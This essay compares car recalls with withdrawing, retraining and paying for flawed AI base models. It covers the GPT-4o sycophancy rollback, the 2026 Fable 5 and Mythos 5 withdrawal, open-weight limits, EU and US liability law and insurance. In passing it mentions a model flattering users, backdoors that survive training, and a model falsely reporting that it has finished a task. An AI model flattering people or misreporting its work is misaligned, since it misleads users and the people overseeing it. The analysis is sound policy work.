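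OpenAI could have stopped the release earlier. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead. Trying an update on a few users first is sensible, but this trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because people often like flattery.

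In an early explanation, OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat it as a reason to block a release, and announce even subtle updates.

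The rollback worked because OpenAI still had a better version. A rollback cannot remove a flaw that every version of a model shares. With this rollback, users also lost the improvements that the update was meant to bring. OpenAI described the older version only as more balanced, not as free of sycophancy, and planned further training to reduce sycophancy.

OpenAI's account concerns its own product, ChatGPT. A rollback's effect on other companies' products depends on how those companies choose a model version. Some use a name that always refers to the provider's latest version, so they receive both flaws and corrections automatically. Others stay on a specific version, which protects them from a bad update, and they can return to an older version themselves if the provider still runs it. But they also miss corrections until they switch, much like a car owner who ignores a recall letter.

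### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a dispute with the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published in Politico, reconstructs the events from anonymous officials' accounts. Two days after Fable's public release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people might be able to get around the model's safeguards. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was responding to a request from the administration. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

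They did not succeed, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

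The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, as a stopgap until the company had strengthened its protections. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus article, such a restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable models. Customers could switch to those models, so the withdrawal may have reduced the risk less than its scope suggests.

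It is unclear how many products lost their model during those 19 days. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few products can have depended on it heavily, and many product makers could presumably return to the model they had used the week before. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a provider withdrew a model that thousands of products had used for a year.

For a product with no substitute, 19 days is a very long outage. A company that promises 99.9% availability can have less than nine hours of downtime a year, and 19 days is about 52 times that. The product maker can prepare by connecting a second provider's model and testing its product with both. Car recalls seldom cause such sudden disruption, because most recalled cars stay on the road until they are repaired. The exceptions are cases where the manufacturer warns owners not to drive, as Fiat Chrysler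 did for cars with Takata airbags.

### Retraining from scratch

Some flaws may require the provider to train a new base model from scratch. For example, a backdoor from the initial training data can survive later stages of training. Every earlier version would also have the flaw, and further training might only hide it. The provider would have to find and remove the harmful data, then repeat the most expensive part of development.

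Retraining also creates work for product makers. They have to test their products with the new model, and those that fine-tuned the old one have to fine-tune again. A company that distilled the old model needs new outputs to train on. Some companies will put off the change, especially if the flaw has never caused them trouble.

The provider has to understand the cause of a flaw before correcting it. If it retrains the model on data that still contain the source of the flaw, its customers will have to change models twice, like the car owners who received temporary Takata inflators that later had to be replaced.

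### How far a correction reaches

In the example of 1,000 products, the provider could not correct every flawed product alone. Of the 700 products with the flaw, 450 called the hosted model. The other 250 used an unmodified copy, a fine-tuned version or a distilled model, and are assumed to run on their makers' own computers. A perfect filter on the provider's computers would correct the first 450, or 64% of the products with the flaw. If the makers of half the other products then corrected them, the total would rise to 575, or 82%.

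Withdrawing the hosted model would stop the same 450 flawed products and 50 without the flaw. It would not affect the other 250. It could make matters worse, because some makers that lost access might download the same model and run it without the provider's filters. A provider that has also published the model's weights therefore has good reason to try a filter before withdrawing the hosted version.

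### Why nobody can call back open weights

A car has an identification number and usually a registered owner, but a downloaded model has neither, and its user can run, rename or share it without contacting the provider. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints". Companies that rent out computing power are one plausible chokepoint, but they could not stop someone from running a model on their own machine.

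The provider can still remove the files from its website, publish a warning and release a corrected version. Removing the files achieves little, however. In August 2024, for example, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its page on Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until their developers changed the address. Copies already on people's computers were unaffected, and another group soon posted the model again on the same site.

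A switch that lets the provider disable its model remotely would not solve this. A computer with no internet connection would never receive the signal, and a user with full control of the software could remove the switch. The licence could require users to stop using the model on request, but the provider would not know who they were.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees raised the same problem with Chinese open-weight models, warning that they would take years to remove once companies had adopted them. The chairs reported that American companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise, and called this a security risk. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

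That estimate is plausible for a model that many companies have built into their products. Each company would have to find every place it uses the model, choose a replacement, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result. But the estimate is a warning from politicians who want restrictions, not a measurement. The difficulty also has little to do with China, since an American provider could not recall open weights it had released either.

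The chairmen recommended developing American open models and barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban on certain uses is more practical than trying to recall the models because the government can enforce it against companies it already deals with. The ban would not remove the models from other products.

### The case for open weights

Open weights also let users repair a model without the provider's help, which a company that builds on GPT-6.2 can't do. A product maker with the weights can fine-tune the model, test the result and start using it the same day. It can also publish the corrected version for others.

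In February 2025, the search company Perplexity repaired a flaw in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that avoided questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025) describes how Perplexity trained the model further to answer these questions and published the new weights. The company reported that the model's reasoning ability had not suffered. Because the original weights were open, Perplexity could make the repair without DeepSeek agreeing that the censored answers were a flaw, whereas users of a hosted model depend on the provider's view of what counts as one.

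Open weights also protect a product from sudden changes, because the provider cannot impose a bad update, as happened with GPT-4o, or withdraw the model overnight. A company running an open model on its own computers would have lost nothing when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026. Outside researchers can also examine the parameters and may discover flaws that the provider missed.

However, anyone who can repair an open model can also remove its safeguards. The *SafeTune* results suggest that even a well-meant repair can weaken them, so companies that correct an open model have to test more than the original flaw. Many product makers lack the staff for that. A good repair by one company also doesn't reach the others automatically.

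Open weights therefore suit a capable product maker that wants to keep its own product working. They are much less suitable if a flaw is so dangerous that every copy needs correcting, because nobody can ensure that. A provider should look for such flaws before it publishes the weights.

### Who can order a withdrawal in the United States

NHTSA can order recalls of defective cars, but no US agency has a similar general power over AI models. The June order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes these controls as "unprecedented".

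Export controls are a poor substitute for a recall law because they govern who may have access to a technology, not whether it works safely. Under the order, American users lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. A provider that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, who could also have misused the models if the safeguards were too weak.

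The procedure was also much faster. Anthropic's case went from a first warning to an order in about a day, whereas NHTSA took just over six months to issue its order even in the urgent case of the DTN inflators. Speed matters when a model is already public, but Anthropic had little chance to dispute the evidence. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) called for a regulatory system that would give companies and the government more stability.

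President Trump's Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, led to a government framework for advanced models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework by October, which left it unclear which models it covered. Providers therefore couldn't read in advance what would lead the government to seek a withdrawal.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has a narrower power. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, required the company to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The case concerned how the company had obtained and used the photos, not whether the models were faulty.

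An order against open weights might also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether US law treats weights as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. If courts treated weights as speech, the government would find it harder to stop a provider from publishing them.

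### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for something close to a base model, comply with its legal duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

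The Commission can first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and the provider promises to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding instead of seeking a withdrawal. A company that builds products on a model can also complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules, which gives the company a way to report a flaw that the provider ignores.

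Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed a different part of the law, the duties for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for those duties as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

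One of the postponed duties requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately and to inform the companies that use it. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a carmaker's duty to begin a recall without waiting for an order. The Commission can already act against a flawed base model, but the makers of high-risk products built on that model do not yet have this duty.

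For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply and recall as getting a system back or disabling it where it is already in use. The distinction is important for open weights because a provider can comply with an order to withdraw them by removing the files from its website, but it cannot disable the copies people have already downloaded.

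## Who pays for a defect in a shared part or model

The owner of a recalled car normally pays nothing for the repair. In the United States the carmaker pays first and then tries to recover the money from the supplier. How much it gets back depends on their contract, the evidence about what caused the defect, and whether the supplier has the money.

### How carmakers recover money from suppliers

Because a US carmaker is legally responsible for the parts it buys, it can't ask owners to wait until the supplier accepts the blame. The supply contract governs any claim the carmaker then makes against the supplier. It usually contains a warranty, in which the supplier promises that the part meets an agreed specification. It may also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover certain of the carmaker's losses. To use either, the carmaker generally has to show that the part caused the problem. This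 is easier with a production fault, because engineers can compare the part with its drawings. With a design fault, the supplier may reply that it built what the carmaker ordered, or that the carmaker used the part in a way they hadn't agreed on.

### The Bolt and Kona batteries

Who pays can vary widely, as two battery recalls in 2021 show. In both, companies in South Korea's LG group had supplied batteries that could catch fire.

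General Motors (GM) recalled all 143,000 of its Chevrolet Bolt electric cars, according to TTNews' *GM Gets LG to Cover $1.9 Billion in Bolt EV Recall Costs*. In October 2021, General Motors (2021) announced that LG Electronics would reimburse it because of manufacturing defects in the battery modules. GM expected to recover $1.9 billion of the $2.0 billion in charges it had recorded.

Hyundai recalled 81,701 Kona and Ioniq electric cars and Elec City buses. On 4 March 2021, Hyundai and LG Energy Solution said they had agreed to share the cost but did not disclose the ratio. Their accounts give a rough idea of it. Hyundai set aside 386.6 billion won and the LG side an estimated 660 to 680 billion, according to Lee and Choi's *Hyundai Motor-LG Energy Solution to Share KRW 1 Trillion Kona Recall Cost*. The table uses 670 billion for LG and converts won to dollars at $900 million per 1 trillion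 won, the rate in KED Global's *Hyundai, LG Energy agree to split EV recall costs*.

| | Chevrolet Bolt | Hyundai Kona, Ioniq and Elec City |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 143,000 | 81,701 |
| Total cost in the accounts | $2.0 billion | About $950 million |
| Cost per vehicle | $14,000 | $11,600 |
| Carmaker's part, per vehicle | $700 (5%) | $4,300 (37%) |
| Supplier's part, per vehicle | $13,300 (95%) | $7,400 (63%) |

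Hyundai's share of the recall bill is uncertain. Lee and Choi put it at about 30%, as does KED Global, while analysts quoted in Lee's *LG Chem and Hyundai Motor Reach Recall Cost Agreement* put it at about 40%. One reason for the disagreement is that Hyundai valued the new batteries at the price it pays for them, while LG valued them at what they cost to make. If Hyundai's 386.6 billion won was 30% of the bill, the total at Hyundai's prices was about 1,290 billion won, and LG's part was about 900 billion. LG set aside only about 670 billion, so its batteries would have to cost about a quarter less to make than Hyundai pays for them. That is possible, but it can't be confirmed from the published accounts.

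On any of these estimates, General Motors recovered a much larger share than Hyundai. The most likely reason is that General Motors and LG agreed on the cause. In the Kona case, Lee reported in *Hyundai-LG Conflict Over '1 Trillion Kona EV Recall Cost'* that South Korea's transport ministry found some cells from LG's Nanjing factory could short-circuit, but LG denied that battery defects were likely to be the direct cause of the fires. The decision to replace the batteries came before this dispute was settled. According to Asia Economy's *1 Trillion Won Replacement Cost Burden by Each Company*, Hyundai considered paying the whole bill and suing LG afterwards.

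The two companies reached a deal within days of that report. Lee and Choi suggest the companies feared that a long dispute would damage customers' trust. If Hyundai had paid only 5% of the recorded cost, as General Motors did, it would have saved about 330 billion won, or $300 million. Some of the difference between the two carmakers' shares may come from their supply contracts, which are secret.

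### When the supplier cannot pay

A supplier's promise to pay is least reliable when many carmakers use the same part, because they all claim at once. Suppose a supplier has $2 billion for claims and a recall costs each carmaker $500 million. The supplier can pay in full if only one carmaker uses the part, but if ten do, their claims total $5 billion, so each recovers $200 million and bears the other $300 million itself.

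In January 2017, the airbag maker Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud, which is fraud by electronic communication. It had begun submitting false test reports on its inflators in 2000 and had since sold more than $1 billion worth of the inflators, according to Gardnerweb's *U.S. Confirms $1 Billion Takata Airbag Settlement*. The US Department of Justice divided the $1 billion criminal penalty into a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people who had not already settled with Takata, and $850 million for carmakers' recall costs.

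Takata's fine alone could have reached $1.5 billion. Judge George Caram Steeh said a fine that large would probably put the company out of business, which might be fair but would not help victims get paid, according to NPR's *Takata Pleads Guilty In Air Bag Scheme*.

The $850 million fund was for 19 carmakers that were recalling about 70 million inflators in the United States, so it came to about $12 per inflator. Replacing an inflator costs far more. When General Motors had to recall about 7 million vehicles with Takata inflators in 2020, it expected to spend $1.2 billion, or about $170 per vehicle. At that rate, the fund would have covered roughly 7% of the cost.

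Takata filed for bankruptcy in Japan and the United States in June 2017. Key Safety Systems, a Chinese-owned US supplier, bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion, and part of that money went into the carmakers' fund. The carmakers still had to repair every car, so they bore most of the cost. With the recalls of November 2026 they are still paying, and they can no longer bill the old Takata.

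According to Fortune (2017), Kevin Dean, a lawyer for people suing carmakers over the airbags, disputed that the carmakers were simply Takata's victims. He argued that the plea agreement contained misleading statements that could help the carmakers avoid liability.

A fixed fund is also poorly suited to a defect that appears slowly. At the time of the plea, reports had linked the inflators to 11 deaths and more than 180 injuries, so dividing the $125 million equally would have given about $650,000 per case. By November 2026 there had been at least 28 deaths and 400 injuries in the United States, and the same division would give about $290,000. The real payments differ, since many victims settled separately and their injuries varied. But people hurt later have to share a sum that the court set when far fewer cases were known.

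### What owners lose

Even when a recall repair is free, the owner loses time, the use of the car and some of its resale value. US law also lets the carmaker charge for the repair if the first buyer bought the car more than 15 years before the recall notice, although carmakers often waive the charge.

Bolt owners had to limit how far they charged the battery and park outdoors after charging while they waited for a replacement battery. In 2024 General Motors and the LG companies agreed to pay $150 million to settle owners' claims. In the Takata case, Toyota, BMW, Mazda and Subaru agreed in 2017 to a $553 million settlement covering 15.8 million vehicles, about $35 per vehicle. That money also had to pay for finding owners and lending them cars, so many owners would have received little or nothing in cash.

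### What AI providers' contracts cover

A company that builds a product on a hosted base model usually accepts the provider's standard terms, which offer far less compensation than LG paid General Motors. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover companies that use its models through the API, neither side is liable for indirect losses such as lost profits or data. According to *Limitation of Liability Cap* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, neither side can owe more than the customer paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas found similar clauses at 285 of the 352 platforms it follows.

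OpenAI's business terms have a similar limit. A customer can recover at most what it paid OpenAI over the past 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary. Disputes go to binding arbitration instead of court.

To use invented figures, suppose a product maker pays a provider $50,000 a year, and a flaw in the base model costs the product maker $1 million in refunds, repairs and customer claims. If the provider's liability is capped at a year's fees, the product maker can recover at most $50,000, or 5% of its loss, whereas General Motors expected to recover 95%. If a similar cap had applied to the Bolt batteries, which LG supplied over about five years, General Motors might have recovered about a year's worth of purchases, perhaps $400 million of its $2 billion loss.

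A version of OpenAI's terms dated 1 January 2026, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exempts gross negligence, wilful misconduct and each side's indemnities from the cap. A provider could therefore owe much more than the cap if it hid a known flaw, as Takata hid its test results, but probably not if it tested its model reasonably well and missed a flaw.

The indemnities are of little help with a flawed model, because they deal mainly with other risks. The indemnity for API customers in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) includes claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. That would help a product maker whose chatbot reproduced a copyrighted article, but not one whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Anthropic's terms also include an indemnity clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, that requires the customer to defend Anthropic against outside claims over data the customer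 supplied, or over use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

Contracts also have few terms about repairs. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement requires the company to notify customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. An update that made a model more flattering, like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, might not require notice, since the model could still do everything it did before.

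Providers have a reasonable argument for the cap. A request that costs a fraction of a cent may come from a game or from a tool that calculates drug doses, and the provider often can't tell which. If it had to cover every loss, it would have to charge all customers for the risks of a few. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but small product makers usually can't. A product maker that downloads open weights for free has no fees to recover, and such models normally come "as is", without any warranty.

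Under these standard terms, a product maker should expect to bear nearly all its own losses from a flaw in the base model. The terms do not bind the product's users, whose rights depend on the law.

### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law but keeps the principle of liability without fault, under which a manufacturer must compensate a person harmed by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

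The new directive makes software a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and names providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not mention base models separately, but it defines a component as any "tangible or intangible" item that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects to it. A base model inside a tutoring app would very probably count as a component.

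If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim from either the component maker or the product maker. Each is liable for the full amount (joint and several liability). The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other (recourse).

Suppose a flaw in a hosted base model leads a health app to give advice that injures a user, causing €100,000 in damage. The user can claim the whole sum from the app's maker or, if that company has gone bankrupt, from the model's provider. No contract can limit what the injured person receives, so the provider's 12-month cap does not affect the user's claim.

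The cap may still limit what one company can recover from the other. If the app's maker pays the €100,000 and its contract limits recourse to €20,000 in annual fees, it could be left with €80,000 to bear itself. Whether such a limit holds depends on national law. The directive addresses only small software suppliers, allowing a manufacturer that uses their software to agree in advance not to seek recourse from them. The largest base-model providers are too big to benefit from that rule. But *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Germany's draft law left the rule out as unnecessary because ordinary contract law already covered such agreements. Larger providers may therefore be able to rely on contract law too.

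A provider has several defences. For example, it doesn't have to pay if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. This would matter for the mental-health chatbot described earlier, whose language model did not cause the false alarm.

A provider can also argue that the defect arose after it released the model. This defence does not cover defects caused by software or missing safety updates while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. The directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, so the provider of a hosted model stays responsible for what its updates do. If a product maker downloads the model's weights and introduces the flaw by fine-tuning them, the provider has a better chance of escaping liability.

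Someone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer, but can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they did not change. This may be simple for a car, since a garage that fits a new engine can show that it never touched the brakes. Fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model, so a product maker would have trouble identifying any part it left alone. It might instead show that the original base model gives the same harmful answer, but no court has yet decided whether that is enough.

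Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, injured people normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This may be very hard with AI, so a court must presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would have excessive technical difficulty proving it. The directive's introduction also says courts should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same "production series" as one already proven defective. This could matter for shared models because all unmodified copies might count as one series, but fine-tuned versions are harder to classify.

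A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. This exemption might cover a backdoor with an unknown trigger, but it would not cover a flaw that any researcher could find with 60 test requests.

### Harm the directive leaves out

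The directive protects only people, not companies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination, although other laws may.

These limits exclude much of the harm a flawed base model can do. A model that reveals private data, prefers men for certain jobs or falsely reports that it has finished a task would not by itself give anyone a claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A product maker also cannot use the directive to recover its own lost sales from the provider.

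### Free software and open weights

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, an injured person can claim from that company but not from the software's developer. This is sensible for volunteer projects, because few people would publish free software if they could be held liable for a stranger's product.

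It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model's weights. Charging no fee isn't enough, because the directive counts free products supplied in the course of business as being on the market. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software developer's guide to the new rules, tentatively concludes that a business purpose matters more than a price of zero. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people may use the model, so it may not count as open-source software. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption.

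Many open-weight models come from outside Europe. A person injured by a flaw in one can also claim compensation from the importer, so a European company that brings a Chinese model to market could be liable for a flaw it neither caused nor knew about.

### Uneven national laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In late summer 2026, three of the 27 member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but five days before the deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reported.

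In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not allow them to treat a cloud service as a product.

National laws also differ. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that are keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law has no such defence. The same undiscoverable flaw in a base model could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

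The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from provider to product maker. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules, even within the centrist alliance that supports the Commission's president.

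### Suppliers of models in US courts

The United States has no comparable federal law, so claims over AI products depend mainly on state law. Under the usual rule, a parts supplier is liable if the part itself was defective. The supplier may also be liable for a sound part if it played a substantial role in fitting the part into the product and this made the product dangerous.

A Florida case tested whether this rule could apply to the supplier of a model. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, alleging that the service relied on Google's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, found the allegations strong enough for most of the case to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and accepted that Google could be liable as the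 maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the model was defective or what share of the harm Google should pay for.

Two U.S. Senate bills would assign liability for AI defects differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design. A company that deploys a system would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, as long as the developers publish enough about how the models work.

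Under a narrower California rule, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The rule doesn't set out how companies should divide the cost.

Product makers have little to gain from these rules. US courts generally don't let a business use product liability law to recover purely financial losses from a supplier, so it has to rely on its contract with the supplier, which caps how much it can recover.

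### Why insurers worry about shared models

A company that can't recover a loss from its supplier may hope its insurer will pay. Insurance works well when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 product makers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million, and the total will stay below about $135 million in 999 years out of 1,000.

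Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same base model and that a tenth of the risk comes from flaws in it. The expected cost is still about $100 million a year, but each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that every customer claims at once, which would cost $10 billion. Premiums that only covered the expected claims would take a century to raise that much. If the customers were divided equally among ten unrelated models, one flaw would cost about $1 billion. The insurer could survive that more easily, though it would be about ten times as likely to happen.

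The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

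In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A product maker can therefore no longer assume that its ordinary policy covers a flaw in the base model it uses, though a few companies sell insurance specifically for AI errors.

In Europe, the new directive may add to the problem by creating liabilities that older policies were not written for. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warned that businesses could have gaps in their cover and urged brokers to check existing policies. Reed Smith gave companies similar advice, naming software, data loss and psychological injury as risks to check.

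Carmakers face correlated claims too, but they know which part each car contains and can estimate the cost of a recall. An insurer often doesn't know which base models its customers use. If it asked every customer and charged higher premiums to those using the most common models, product makers would have a financial reason to use different ones.

### Where the cost should fall

The best argument for making the provider pay is that only the provider can correct a base model for everyone. Suppose that the earlier product maker, with its $50,000 in annual fees, is one of 1,000 that use the same model. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost each of them $1 million, and that the provider could find and remove the flaw for $20 million. The expected loss is $100 million, so the work is worthwhile. But if contracts limit the provider's liability to a year's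 fees, it would owe at most $50 million, and its expected cost is only $5 million. On those figures alone, the provider would save money by leaving the flaw in place.

No product maker would pay the $20 million alone either, since its own expected loss is $100,000. All 1,000 could split the cost at $20,000 each, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A provider has other reasons to remove flaws, mainly the fear of losing customers, but that fear is weaker if customers can't tell whether the flaw is in the model or the product.

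But there are good reasons not to put the whole cost on the provider. The product maker decides whether a model will write advertisements or advise patients, and it can add filters, warnings or human checks that suit the use. If the provider paid for everything, careless product makers would cost it as much as careful ones. It might refuse customers in medicine or stop publishing open weights. Claims over a serious enough flaw could also bankrupt even a large provider, as they did Takata.

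Putting the whole cost on the product maker would be simple for the injured person, who knows whose product it was. US recall law takes this approach by making the carmaker responsible for every part. But carmakers are large companies that can inspect parts, demand test results and bargain with suppliers. A five-person company that calls a hosted model can do very little of this. If its insurance also excludes AI, the company may close after a large claim, leaving injured users with nothing.

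Making both companies liable to the injured person, as the European directive does, is the better rule because it protects the user if either company fails. The main objection is that a rich provider may end up paying for a poor product maker's carelessness. A provider can limit that risk by checking high-risk customers or requiring them to carry insurance, whereas a user can do neither.

The companies would then have to divide the cost according to the cause. The Bolt and Kona recalls suggest that this goes much better when both sides accept the same evidence. With AI, the contract could base the division on the test described earlier, which sends the harmful request to the base model without the product maker's additions. If the failure persisted, the provider would pay most of the cost; otherwise the product maker would. But this would achieve little if the provider's share were still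 capped at a year's fees. A higher cap for flaws that the test traces to the base model would give the provider a stronger reason to look for them, while still limiting how much it could owe if many claims arrived at once.
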